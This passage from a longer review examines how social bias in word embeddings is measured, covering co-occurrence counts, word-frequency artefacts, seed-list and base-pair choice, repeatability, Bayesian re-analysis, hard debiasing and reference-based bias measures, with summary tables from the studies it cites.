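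Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to similarities between contexts. "Nurse" can move closer to "she" because both occur near many of the same words. But those shared contexts are also in the corpus, so whether training added bias or captured more of the bias already in the text depends on what kind of association the researcher wants to measure.

### First-order and second-order association

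Two words have a first-order association if they occur near each other, and a second-order association if they occur near the same other words. The phrase "male nurse" is a first-order association and is more frequent than "female nurse", but second-order associations still place "nurse" closer to "female". Bolukbasi and colleagues consider this an advantage of embeddings.

Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, argue that second-order associations bring in irrelevant words. They built vectors from Wikipedia in which each entry stands for one context word, to see which words contributed most to a score. The five that contributed most to the female score for "nurse" were "midwife", "nurse", "matron", "nursing" and "Filipina". "Billionaire" and "banker" were among those that contributed to the male score for "CEO".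 They object that a word shouldn't count as female because it shares with "she" a context such as "midwife", which is neutral by its dictionary definition.

This objection is fair if the question is how often writers refer to nurses as women. It is weaker if the question is whether nursing belongs to a group of subjects that writers associate with women, because then "midwife" is relevant. A later version of the paper, *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018), makes the softer claim that whether the extra words are irrelevant depends on "what one aims to quantify as bias".

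### Counting instead of training

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, suggest leaving out the embedding altogether. Their measure is the difference between a word's PMI with a list of female words, A, and its PMI with a list of male words, B. The word's own frequency cancels, which leaves

Bias(w) = log [ p(w|A) / p(w|B) ]

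This is the ratio in the RIPA formula, taken directly from the counts. For "nurse" in Wikipedia, the bias is 1.32, so the word is 3.73 times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male one. The phrase "male nurse" doesn't distort this result because the lists also include "she", "her", "he" and "his", and the count covers ten words on either side. The problem Bolukbasi and colleagues describe is most serious for someone who counts only phrases like "male nurse" and "female nurse".

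The measure also has a confidence interval. If the word occurs f_A times near female words and f_B times near male ones, and is rare compared with all the other words there, the 95% interval is approximately

Bias(w) ± 1.96 · √( 1/f_A + 1/f_B )

With twelve occurrences near each group and a bias of log 3, the interval runs from 0.30 to 1.90, so the true ratio could be from about 1.3 to 6.7. With 1,200 occurrences near each group, the range for the ratio would narrow to about 2.8 to 3.3. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats every co-occurrence as independent, and an article about one nurse can contain dozens of them.

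Valentini and colleagues repeated Caliskan and colleagues' comparisons of measured bias with official statistics, using word vectors and co-occurrence counts from the same Wikipedia text. For occupations, the correlation between measured bias and women's share was 0.71 with skip-gram, 0.71 with GloVe and 0.69 with PMI, which is computed directly from the counts. For first names, the correlations were 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78. In these comparisons, the count-based measure matched the statistics about as well as the trained vectors did.

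Rekabsaz and colleagues found an advantage for first-order measures. They used counts and a smoothed alternative that still uses the embedding. In the smoothed version, the dot product of skip-gram's word vector for "nurse" and its context vector for "she" estimates how strongly the two words occur together. The table gives rank correlations with the share of women in 40 occupations in one dataset and 96 in another.

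| Source of the scores | Second-order, 40 occupations | First-order, 40 occupations | Second-order, 96 occupations | First-order, 96 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI values, negative ones set to zero | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| GloVe | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Skip-gram | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The first-order correlations are described as consistently higher, but GloVe is an exception for the 40 occupations. The comparison also assumes that the gender balance in Wikipedia matches that of the American workforce. If Wikipedia has disproportionately many articles about male nurses, an accurate measure of the text should differ from the employment figures.

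Direct counts have drawbacks, especially for historians. They miss synonyms. A newspaper that calls nurses "Mrs Smith" and "Miss Jones" contributes nothing unless those titles are on the list of gendered words, so Valentini and colleagues recommend longer lists. Many related words also never occur near each other in a small corpus. If "logical" occurs three times near female words and thirty times near male words in a decade of newspapers, the confidence interval runs from less than a third of the estimated ratio to more than three times that ratio. An embedding can draw on the other contexts of "logical", but it gives no interval to show how much they help.

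### A corpus without meaning

In a 2023 paper, Valentini and colleagues randomly shuffled all the words of Wikipedia to separate the effect of the text from that of the training method. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, so no word had any real association with gender. They made five shuffled versions, trained skip-gram and GloVe on each, and averaged the bias scores.

With both algorithms, more frequent words still scored as more male, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. Rare words leaned female with GloVe and slightly male with skip-gram. PMI scores did not clearly depend on frequency and leaned slightly male throughout. Valentini and colleagues had seen similar patterns in ordinary text. In a widely used GloVe embedding, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words tended to lean male and rarer words female.

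Frequent words may end up closer to "he" than to "she" because embeddings represent a word's frequency along with its meaning. Words that are frequent tend to have similar vectors, and "he" is more frequent than "she".

Shuffled text shows that the method can produce a bias by itself, but it probably exaggerates the problem, since frequency is the only thing left for the vectors to represent. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) therefore ran another experiment with real sentences. They deleted random sentences containing "he" until it occurred about a million, then 100,000, then 10,000 times. The frequency of "she" hardly changed, and the remaining sentences still used "he" in the same ways.

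The effect differed between the three algorithms. With skip-gram, the gender scores changed mainly for very frequent words. With fastText, every group of words leaned female once "he" was rare enough. GloVe was the most sensitive. Frequent words moved towards the more frequent pronoun, and rare words moved towards the other. When "he" was rarest, "war" and "battle" appeared more female than "hostess", and "lioness" appeared more male than "wrestler". Scores for ethnicity ("african" and "european") and affluence ("rich" and "poor") shifted in similar ways.

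In the most extreme version, "she" was more than 300 times as frequent as "he", which no ordinary corpus would match. In Wikipedia, "he" is about three times as frequent as "she", so reversals like these are unlikely to be common in studies of gender. But smaller shifts matter when a study compares periods. If newspapers gradually write "she" more often, the scores of occupations can change even if reporters describe the occupations as before. A drift towards neutral, like the one Garg and colleagues found, needs checking against pronoun frequencies. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing seed lists with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents until the frequencies match, though they concede that this is difficult when each list contains several words.

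### Names on Twitter

First names differ in frequency far more than pronouns do. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues show how these differences can produce a false finding about society. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas, most posted between 2010 and 2014. Because many areas had too few tweets to train good vectors, they first trained a shared embedding on a sample from all areas, then continued training it on 500,000 tweets from each area separately. They used the WEAT to measure whether African-American names were further from pleasant words than European-American names.

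They compared the WEAT results with five measures of racial attitudes or segregation. The coefficients below are standardized, and an asterisk marks statistical significance. The standard controls include poverty, education, population and region.

| Controls | Implicit bias (IAT) | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
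| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard controls | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of the population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Once van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often Black names appeared in the tweets, none of the five relationships was significant. Without this control, shown in the last row, a researcher could have published the results for implicit and explicit bias as evidence that tweets reveal a region's prejudice. The three negative correlations should have raised doubts even without the control, because areas with more racial resentment had less biased tweets.

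Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place frequent words near other frequent words. In areas where few Black people live, tweets seldom contain Black names, so those names end up closer to the rarer, unpleasant words. The WEAT score for anti-Black bias is then higher, regardless of what people wrote about Black people.

Van Loon and colleagues call the detected bias a complete artefact of the method. The evidence supports this best for implicit bias, where the coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.06 with a control for name frequency. For segregation, the coefficient was −0.12 with each set of controls, so name frequency explained no more than poverty and education did. The frequency of Black names also closely follows the Black share of the population, which may itself affect racial attitudes, so controlling for name frequency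 could remove some real relationships. Even so, any study that compares groups' names across regions or periods needs to control for name frequency, and the usual demographic controls were not a substitute.

### Tracing a score to articles

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) found in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* that measured bias depends heavily on which articles a corpus contains. If bias came only from word frequencies, the choice of articles wouldn't matter as long as the word counts stayed the same. They used 1.41 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 and a WEAT that compares science and arts words with male and female words. GloVe vectors trained on all the articles gave an average effect size of 1.14.

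For each article, they wanted to know how much the effect size would change without it. Training a new embedding 1.41 million times was impossible, so they estimated the change:

1. Subtract the article's co-occurrence counts from those of the whole corpus.
2. Estimate how the vectors of the WEAT words in the article would move, treating all the context vectors as fixed.
3. Recompute the effect size with the new vectors.

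To check the estimates, they removed groups of articles and trained new embeddings on the rest. The estimated effect sizes closely matched the actual ones, with an r² of at least 0.985.

Brunet and colleagues reversed the direction of the WEAT result by removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, or 0.07% of the corpus. They selected articles using GloVe, but removing 10,000 also lowered the effect size in word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11. Most of the influential articles affected the bias in the way their content would suggest. For example, obituaries of male astronomers increased it, while "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" reduced it. Some influential articles contained synonyms of the science or arts words but none of the words themselves, so second-order associations can strongly affect a score.

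This is good evidence that the text affects the score and that the effect carries over from one algorithm to another. Brunet and colleagues also computed the WEAT for 2,000 random sets of words, once with the GloVe vectors and once directly from a table of PMI values. The PMI scores accounted for about 73% of the variation in the GloVe scores. Some of the rest must come from training, including its random starting point.

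But the score can depend on a very small part of the text. Many of the articles that most affected it were about astronomy or contained "hers", because "astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their lists. A rare word's vector is learned from few sentences, so a few articles can shift it, and the WEAT gives it the same weight as the vector for "science" or "she". A score meant to measure how the New York Times wrote about women and science may therefore largely reflect its coverage of astronomers.

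An ordinary gap in an archive would probably change a bias score less than removing these 1,000 articles did, because Brunet and colleagues chose them for their influence. Removing 10,000 articles at random made no significant difference in any of six attempts. The risk is greater when the missing articles have something in common, as they would if a science supplement were lost. A historian could use Brunet and colleagues' method to find the articles that most influence a score, and read them before deciding what the score means.

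## How much do results depend on the chosen words and on chance?

To measure bias in a corpus, a researcher picks seed words and usually trains one embedding on one set of documents, starting from random numbers. Another researcher could reasonably pick different seed words or include a few more documents, and could get different random numbers. The random start makes little difference for most words, but the choice of seed words can reverse a result.

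### Where seed words come from

Antoniak and Mimno sorted the 18 papers in their survey by the sources of their 178 seed lists. Some papers drew on several sources.

| Source of the seed words | Papers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus under study, by frequency or similar statistics | 7 | Words with unintended effects slip in |
| Earlier research on bias | 7 | The words may be rare in the new corpus or mean something else there |
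| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | Researchers trust the words without checking them again |
| The researchers' own selection | 5 | The list reflects the researchers' own biases |
| Dictionaries and sentiment lexicons | 3 | Their makers checked them on other kinds of text |
| Crowd workers | 2 | Popular stereotypes get into the list |
| Census and other population data | 2 | The categories are crude and mostly American |

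Even a respected word list can give misleading results. The unpleasant words that Caliskan and colleagues used include "cancer", "jail" and "poverty". If a newspaper often reports that one ethnic group has high rates of cancer, that group's names may move towards the unpleasant words even if the reporters have nothing against the group.

### Six lists of female words

To see how much the choice matters, Antoniak and Mimno trained skip-gram embeddings on several small corpora, including 197,000 reviews of romance novels and 136,000 reviews of history books and biographies from Goodreads. They repeated the training on 20 bootstrap samples of each corpus. A bootstrap sample is a random draw of documents in which some documents appear more than once and others not at all.

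They imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviewers of romance and reviewers of history and biography differ in how negatively they portray women. They measured how similar each of six published lists of female words was to the average of Caliskan and colleagues' unpleasant words. All six lists gave similar results in the romance reviews, but the results varied widely in the history and biography reviews. Some lists showed no significant difference between the genres, while others showed a much larger gap. The scholar could therefore find a difference or not, depending on which published list they used.

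The six lists are not equally suitable. One contains only stereotyped roles, such as "nanny", "secretary" and "homemaker", and few people would choose it to represent women in general. Two others include "witch", which probably appears near trials and executions in a review of a history book. A careful scholar might reject these lists after reading them, but the survey suggests that many researchers reuse lists without checking them. The problem also affects large corpora, since Antoniak and Mimno found similar variation in the Google News embedding.

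### Pairs in the wrong order

Bolukbasi and colleagues' method needs matched pairs, such as she–he and daughter–son. Antoniak and Mimno kept the twenty words but shuffled the matches, so that "herself" went with "man", "daughter" with "he" and "Mary" with "son". In the *New York Times* vectors, the original pairs had one dominant principal component, but the shuffled pairs had none. This is probably because "daughter" and "he" differ in more than gender, since one is a family word and the other a pronoun, and these extra differences vary from pair to pair.

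The words at the two ends of the leading component changed too. With the original pairs, "herself", "she" and "pregnant" were near one end, and "himself", "his" and "baseball" were near the other. With shuffled pairs, "son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" were all at one end, so the component seems to have reflected family more than gender.

Social class gave the opposite result. Antoniak and Mimno shuffled eight pairs from Kozlowski and colleagues, including rich–poor and richest–poorest, into pairs such as richest–inexpensive and luxury–poorest. The leading component then explained more of the variance. Explained variance measures how closely the differences between paired words follow a single line, whether or not that line represents class. Mismatched pairs can add differences in grammar or subject matter, and if several of these run in the same direction, the component explains more variance.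 A researcher therefore can't assume that the pairing with the highest explained variance is the best measure of class.

How the words are paired doesn't affect Kozlowski and colleagues' results, because they averaged the differences instead of using principal component analysis. The average of the rich words minus the average of the poor words is the same under any pairing. The WEAT is also unaffected because it doesn't use pairs. Hard debiasing does use them, so it is at risk, especially for concepts without natural opposites. The order of the pairs also mattered for lists of Christian and Islamic words, though not for lists of names.

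### Lists that are too similar

Antoniak and Mimno also generated artificial seed lists, each made of a random word and its four nearest neighbours. For nouns of controlled frequency in Wikipedia, the leading component tended to explain less of the variance when two lists were more similar (a correlation of −0.67), which means that more of the difference between them was noise.

Published lists have the same problem. Antoniak and Mimno ranked the whole vocabulary along the line between two lists and measured how far apart the lists' average ranks were, on a scale from 0 to 1. One pair of female and male lists scored 0.909 in the Wikipedia vectors, while another, which includes rare words such as "sororal", scored 0.375. Garg and colleagues' lists of common Black and white surnames scored 0.050, as expected for lists that share 19 of their 20 names.

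But lists that are easy to tell apart can build stereotypes into the measure. One published comparison of Black and white Americans uses roles instead of names. The Black list is "slave", "musician", "runner", "criminal" and "homeless", and the white list includes "manager", "executive" and "hillbilly". These lists are less similar to each other than two lists of first names are, and the leading component explains more of the variance. A direction built from them represents a set of stereotypes, so using it to test whether a corpus associates Black people with crime would be circular.

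### Changing the base pair

Many measures define gender by a single base pair, such as she–he. Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions in the Google News embedding with each of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs, then checked whether each profession leaned the same way with every pair. They used three kinds of score: the difference between two cosines, the relational inner product association (RIPA), and the gender lean of a word's 100 nearest neighbours. Kappa measures this agreement, and is 0 if the pairs agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree.

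| Score | Agreement on direction (kappa) | Changes of base pair that moved the score by more than one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between cosines | 0.45 | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 66% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.29 | 71% |

With RIPA, "surgeon" leans male if the pair is she–he and female if it is woman–man. Even on the two better scores, only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way with all ten pairs. Some of these reversals are trivial, because a word close to zero can change sign after a tiny shift, but the last column shows that many shifts were larger.

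Such reversals are likely given the angles between the pairs' differences. The average cosine of 0.5 between the ten differences corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. If words pointed in random directions, two differences at that angle would give opposite signs to a third of them (60/180). Kappa would then be about 0.33, so the 0.45 for professions is only modestly higher than the value expected for words that have nothing to do with gender. Ethayarajh and colleagues gave man–woman and king–queen as an example of pairs that are interchangeable for RIPA, but when Zhang and colleagues swapped one for the other, the direction of bias reversed for 91 of the 320 professions.

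The form of a word also affects its score. With the pair she–he, "surgeon" leans male but "surgeons" leans female. Capitalising the pair gal–guy produced scores that barely agreed with the original ones (a kappa of 0.03 for the difference between cosines).

Zhang and colleagues then tried words whose gender they knew in advance. For animal names such as "hen" and "rooster", the average kappa was at best 0.42. For personality traits that an American psychologist had classed as masculine or feminine in 1974, such as "assertive" and "compassionate", it was below 0.2. Stereotypes may have changed since 1974, which could explain some of the poor result for traits but not the result for animal names. The result for traits is a reason for caution in historical studies, which often score adjectives.

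### How repeatable are the scores?

In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion about some of the same scores. They trained skip-gram and GloVe 32 times each, from different random starts, on Wikipedia articles and on two Reddit forums about science and history. They used 23 base pairs and asked three questions.

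- Does a new random start change the scores? For most words it did not. With skip-gram on Wikipedia, only 0.1% of the full vocabulary had poor repeatability, and among 10,000 common words the share was 0.01%.
- Do different base pairs, or different words for the same concept, give consistent scores? Mostly yes, but the eight words for mathematics were consistent in the science forum and much less so in the history forum.
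- Do the three kinds of score agree? By the researchers' main measure they agreed poorly. Even so, the scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 with one another across words, so they rank words in similar ways.

The favourable result for base pairs does not contradict Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues compared single pairs, while Du and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, which measures the consistency of a whole set. If n pairs give scores with equal variances and an average correlation of r, it is

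α = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

With 23 pairs and an average correlation of only 0.1, alpha is 2.3 / 3.2 ≈ 0.72, which is above the usual threshold of 0.7. Individual pairs can therefore disagree often while their average is fairly stable, which is a good reason to average over many pairs rather than rely on any one of them.

A repeatable score can still be wrong. For example, a bias score that reflects word frequency can come out the same in all 32 runs. Du and colleagues do not settle whether the scores measure gender bias at all.

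### What a permutation test leaves out

The WEAT's permutation test only regroups the chosen words within one set of vectors, so it can't measure how the result would change with other words, other documents or another training run.

Psychologists have known for half a century that results can depend on which words a researcher chooses. Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025), in *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, retell an example that Herbert Clark published in 1973. Two researchers test the same hypothesis with different samples of 20 words, each treating the sample as if it were the whole language, and get statistically significant results that contradict each other.

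Mirzaev and colleagues tested how the choice of words affects comparisons of corpora by recomputing direct bias many times with random draws from the gendered and neutral word lists. Reddit's politics forum had scored as more biased than its pictures forum, but this difference was well within the variation from the words (p > 0.5). The programming forum still scored as more biased than the politics forum (p < 0.001). Redrawing words from a list is a stricter test than permuting them, but it can't show the effect of words missing from the list.

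Results also depend on which documents happen to be in the corpus. In their 2018 paper, Antoniak and Mimno trained embeddings on six small corpora in three ways: on the same documents in the same order, on the same documents in random order, and on bootstrap samples of the documents. Any variation in the first condition comes from the algorithm's random numbers, and the bootstrap adds the effect of which documents are included. For some words, the ten nearest neighbours from two bootstrap samples shared no words. Small corpora and long documents increased the variation. For example, a defendant's name can appear hundreds of times in one court opinion and nowhere else, so its vector depends on whether that opinion is in the sample.

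Even with the documents fixed, a rare word has an uncertain vector because it has few co-occurrences. Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, worked out how to measure this for GloVe. If one treats the context vectors as known, fitting a word's vector is an ordinary weighted regression, and the standard formula gives its uncertainty:

Σ_w = σ_w² ( Σ_c f(X_wc) v_c v_cᵀ )⁻¹

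Here X_wc is the co-occurrence count of word w with context c, f converts it to a weight, v_c is the context vector, and σ_w² measures how poorly the fitted vector reproduces the counts. More co-occurrences make the sum larger and its inverse smaller, so the position of a common word like "she" is more certain than that of a rarer word like "illumination".

They applied this to American texts from 1900 to 1999. The WEAT effect size was highest for career and family, but not significantly higher than for science and arts (p = 0.11). They also compared how close Asian and white surnames were to words such as "devious" and "bizarre". The score was higher for the most frequent Asian surnames than for the full list, probably because the frequent ones include "Mao" and other names of historical figures. Researchers often drop rare surnames as unreliable, which would exaggerate the bias in this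 case.

When Vallebueno and colleagues computed the same score for each decade, they found no significant trend. They conclude that researchers should test the significance of trends like those Garg and colleagues reported. Their result doesn't refute Garg and colleagues' account of Asian surnames, which concerned changes in the adjectives associated with those names. A single decade also contains much less text, so a real trend could easily go undetected.

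### A Bayesian re-analysis

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* criticizes published results more broadly, because the WEAT treats each target word's average similarity as a single data point. These averages vary less than the individual similarities, so dividing a small difference by the averages' standard deviation can make it look large.

The paper describes a simulation with 16 target words and two lists of eight attribute words, in which all the distances are random and no bias exists. One sample had an effect size of 1.27, although a plot of its distances showed no clear pattern. According to the paper, about 38% of such samples have an effect at least as extreme. That figure does not fit the model described, because with 16 words and no bias, an effect size of 1.27 or more in either direction should occur only about 1% of the time. When the target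 words are interchangeable, a permutation test rarely gives a false alarm. The simulation still shows that a large effect size can occur with a small difference in actual similarities, which cannot be seen from the effect size alone.

The re-analysis itself is more useful. It keeps every distance between a group word and an attribute word, and sorts the attributes into four kinds: stereotypes of that group, stereotypes of another group, and, as controls, neutral descriptions of people and unrelated words. A hierarchical Bayesian model then estimates the average distance for each kind, overall and for each group word, with an interval for each estimate.

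| Word lists | Embeddings | Result of the re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT, flowers and insects | Google News, GloVe, Reddit | Associated words slightly closer, but hardly closer than unrelated words |
| WEAT, mathematics and arts | Reddit | No systematic difference |
| Religion | Google News, GloVe, Reddit | A group's own stereotypes no closer than those of other groups |
| Gender and occupations | Google News, GloVe | Own and opposite stereotypes about equally close |

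The paper concludes that with such short lists there is usually no strong reason to claim systematic bias. This does not show that the bias is absent, because wide intervals are compatible with both a real association and none. The comparison also relies partly on whether intervals overlap, which the paper calls crude. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is clearly above zero. The result for flowers and insects is a useful check, because almost everyone finds flowers more pleasant, yet the method detects only a slight difference.

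The re-analysis casts more doubt on a published claim about debiasing. Manzini and three colleagues proposed mean average cosine distance (MAC), which averages the distances between all the group words and all the stereotype words. A value of 1 means the words are on average unrelated. Hard debiasing for religion appeared clearly successful, raising the MAC of a Reddit embedding from 0.859 to 0.934 (p = 3 × 10⁻⁷).

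But MAC mixes every group with every stereotype, so the distance between "quran" and "greedy", a stereotype of Jews, counts as much as the distance between "quran" and "terrorist". The Bayesian model separates stereotypes of a group from stereotypes of other groups. Debiasing had pushed most words further apart, including neutral descriptions of people that needed no correction. For "muslim", the stereotypes of Muslims kept their position relative to the other attributes, while for "christian" and "jew", the stereotypes of the group and those of other groups switched order. MAC had therefore improved even though much of the pattern it was supposed to measure remained.

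### What the variation costs each use

| What varies | Cost in the upstream use | Cost in the downstream use |
|---|---|---|
| Seed words and base pairs | Two corpora differ with one list and not with another | The correction removes the wrong direction, or passes a test that it would fail with other words |
| Documents | A few articles pass for the habits of a newspaper | Little for a finished embedding, since its vectors no longer change |
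| Random start | A difference between training runs passes for a difference between periods | Developers who retrain the embedding have to test it again |
| Rare words | A chance position passes for an attitude towards a group | A test gives false reassurance about uncommon names |

The choice of words is the main danger for an engineer who corrects a finished embedding. If the engineer computes a "gender direction" from badly matched word pairs, neutralising could remove part of the difference between family words and other words and leave much of the gender information in place. Testing the result with the same pairs might not reveal the mistake.

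A historian faces every source of variation at once. In the invented example of "nurse", the word's female lean falls from 0.15 to 0.05 between two periods. The decline is probably real if using other reasonable seed lists changes each score by 0.02, but if it changes each score by 0.10, the historian can't tell whether the newspapers changed.

### Several lists, many samples

Antoniak and Mimno recommend comparing each seed list with alternatives that have different properties. They also recommend checking the words' frequency, part of speech and similarity, and the order of any pairs. Du and colleagues found that singular pairs such as boy–girl give more repeatable scores than plural pairs such as boys–girls.

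To account for variation in the documents, Antoniak and Mimno advise training on many bootstrap samples and averaging the similarities, which gave stable results in every case they tested. Researchers should also report the spread, because an average over 20 samples can look precise even when the samples disagree. Vallebueno and colleagues' intervals are faster to compute, but they measure uncertainty from limited co-occurrence data, not from the choice of documents. A word that appears once in each of many similar documents may hardly change between bootstrap samples and still have too few co-occurrences for a reliable vector. The intervals can be computed only for words with more distinct context words than the vectors have dimensions. In a collection of *New York Times* articles, that included 36% of words with 300-dimensional vectors and 96% with 50-dimensional vectors.

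Later researchers can't always find the seed words a study used. Antoniak and Mimno surveyed 18 papers and could not locate the full seed list for one of them, and for several they could not tell which list belonged to which experiment. They ask researchers to publish every list in full, with a definition of the concept, the reason for choosing the words, and a label that links the list to the experiments that used it.

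## Can one measure, or one corrected embedding, serve both uses?

Checking a bias score against other word lists, other documents and outside evidence is slow. Engineers and historians could avoid some of this work if they could share a corrected embedding or a validated measure. Whether they can share a corrected embedding is the easier question, because hard debiasing deletes the differences that a historian wants to compare.

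### What the correction erases

In the three-dimensional example of hard debiasing, "nurse" moved from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0, 1, 0). Suppose "engineer" had started at (−0.6, 0.8, 0), as far towards the male side as "nurse" was towards the female side. Neutralising also moves it to (0, 1, 0). Real vectors would still differ in their hundreds of other entries, and Gonen and Goldberg's classifier could use those differences to guess which word had leaned female. But they had to train it on the original scores, which someone with only the corrected embedding doesn't have.

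If a historian uses the equalized pairs to score occupations in an embedding that has undergone both steps of hard debiasing, every occupation scores zero. The correlation between these scores and women's share of each occupation is then undefined rather than zero, because the scores don't vary.

In *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018) measured the loss from a simpler correction. They used GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire, and 62 occupations with reliable UK employment figures. Before correction, the occupations' gender scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the balance of men and women in those jobs. After they removed a single direction, himself − herself, from every word, the correlation fell to 0.178. This is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.167), although with 62 occupations a true value of up to about 0.4 would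 also fit. Removing one direction can lower the correlation this much because direct gender bias is mainly in the first principal component, as a team including Tomer Caspi (2026) found in several embeddings.

Kozlowski and colleagues argue in their preprint that embeddings are biased only because they accurately reflect biased cultures, so an analyst of culture will rarely want to debias one. For example, in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) measured gender bias in 2018 tweets from 99 countries and 51 regions of the United States, and compared it with official gaps between women and men in education, politics, economics and health. If they had first hard-debiased each place's vectors and then scored neutral words with the equalized pairs, all 150 places would have had the same score.

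### What the correction leaves behind

A corrected embedding can still contain gender bias. In Sutton and colleagues' vectors, male first names were closer to words for work and female names to words for family. Removing the gender direction narrowed this gap by only 37.5% for the names that Caliskan and colleagues had used, and by 66% for a longer list of baby names. A historian using the corrected vectors could therefore find almost no gender bias with pronouns but a good deal with names, and the difference would come from the correction rather than the text.

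Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, searched for biases without choosing them in advance. Their program needs only an embedding and a long list of first names:

1. It sorts the names into 12 groups by the similarity of their vectors.
2. It sorts 30,000 frequent words into 64 topics, such as food or occupations.
3. For each topic and each group of names, it picks the three words most distinctive of that group.
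4. It repeats the search after 10,000 random rotations of the name vectors, to find out how strong the best three words would be by chance.

The last step is necessary because a search through thousands of words will always turn up a few close ones. In the original Google News embedding, the program found 235 significant associations. For the 12 strongest topics, American crowd workers matched the words to the names by common stereotype, and their most popular choice agreed with the program's in 72% of cases.

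Swinger and colleagues then ran the program on the hard-debiased version. The names still separated partly by gender, but only two of the 12 groups were at least 95% female or 95% male, down from four in the original vectors. The most heavily male groups no longer had any significant associations. Ethnic associations remained, as one would expect from a correction for gender, and a group of mostly Hispanic names was still close to "undocumented".

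The correction also changed some of the associations that remained. In the original vectors, two groups of names had the largest shares of Black Americans, one mostly female and the other almost entirely male. The program linked the male group with "aggravated robbery", "aggravated assault" and "felonious assault". In the corrected vectors there is one such group, about half female, and the program links it with the same three charges. Someone studying only the corrected embedding would miss that these words had been attached to men's names. This is a single example, and the sorting method can divide names differently from one run to the next, but it is a reason not to treat a corrected embedding as the original with only gender removed.

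### A measure with an adjustable standard

Measuring bias leaves the vectors as they are, so a shared measure is more plausible than a shared correction. Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, proposed one that makes the user state the standard. They define bias as the divergence between the associations someone observes and a set of reference associations. For an embedding, they average the vectors of each word list and compute the cosine xⱼ between the concept and each social group j. They then turn the cosines into shares and add up the differences from the reference shares rⱼ:

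pⱼ = xⱼ / Σ xᵢ

bias = Σ |pⱼ − rⱼ|

In an invented example, the cosine between "nurse" and "she" is 0.40 and the cosine between "nurse" and "he" is 0.25, so their shares of the sum are 0.62 and 0.38. A correction that makes both cosines 0.30 would make the shares equal.

| Reference | Bias before correction | Bias after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Equal association with women and men | 0.23 | 0 |
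| A workforce that is 90% female | 0.57 | 0.80 |

The same correction removes the bias by one standard and increases it by the other. This is the best argument for a shared measure, since an engineer and a historian could use one formula and disagree openly about the reference. The formula can also handle more than two groups, which most earlier measures can't. The 0.62 in the second row is a share of the total similarity, not the proportion of nurses who are women. Even in a corpus where every nurse was "she", the word "nurse" would keep some similarity to "he".

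### Eight standards

Bommasani and Liang took their tests from measurement modelling, the theory social scientists use to justify measures of things nobody can observe directly, such as prejudice. It requires a measure to be valid, meaning it captures what it is supposed to, and reliable, meaning it gives stable results.

| Standard | Requirement | Evidence from Bommasani and Liang |
|---|---|---|
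| Face validity | Passes basic sanity checks | "Nurse" leans female and "carpenter" male |
| Content validity | Matches the theory of what it measures | The formula follows their definition of bias |
| Convergent validity | Agrees with other credible measures | Automatic counts in text agree with human readers (rank correlation 0.90) |
| Predictive validity | Predicts related things | Correlates with American employment figures |
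| Hypothesis validity | Helps answer scientific questions | They used it to test debiasing methods |
| Consequential validity | Has good effects when people use it | A benchmark adopted it; the effects are still unknown |
| Agreement between annotators | Different people judge alike | Five researchers agreed well on 40 passages (kappa 0.79) |
| Sensitivity | Small changes in settings matter little | Shorter word lists gave similar scores (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 for embeddings) |

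Some of this evidence is limited. The comparison with human readers covers only eight professions, and two of them are "businessman" and "businesswoman", which any measure should get right. The sensitivity test used shorter word lists sampled from the full lists, so it doesn't show whether the results would hold with words chosen by a different researcher.

The employment test is more informative because Bommasani and Liang ran earlier measures on the same word lists. In one version, they compared the average bias of 104 professions with labour statistics for each decade of the twentieth century. In the other, they compared the bias of individual professions with labour statistics for 2010. The table gives the rank correlations.

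| Measure | Gender, by decade | Gender, by profession | Race, by decade | Race, by profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.05 | – | – |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues (RIPA) | 0.26 | 0.07 | – | – |
| Caliskan and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Garg and colleagues, cosines | 0.76 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Garg and colleagues, distances | 0.13 | 0.55 | – | – |
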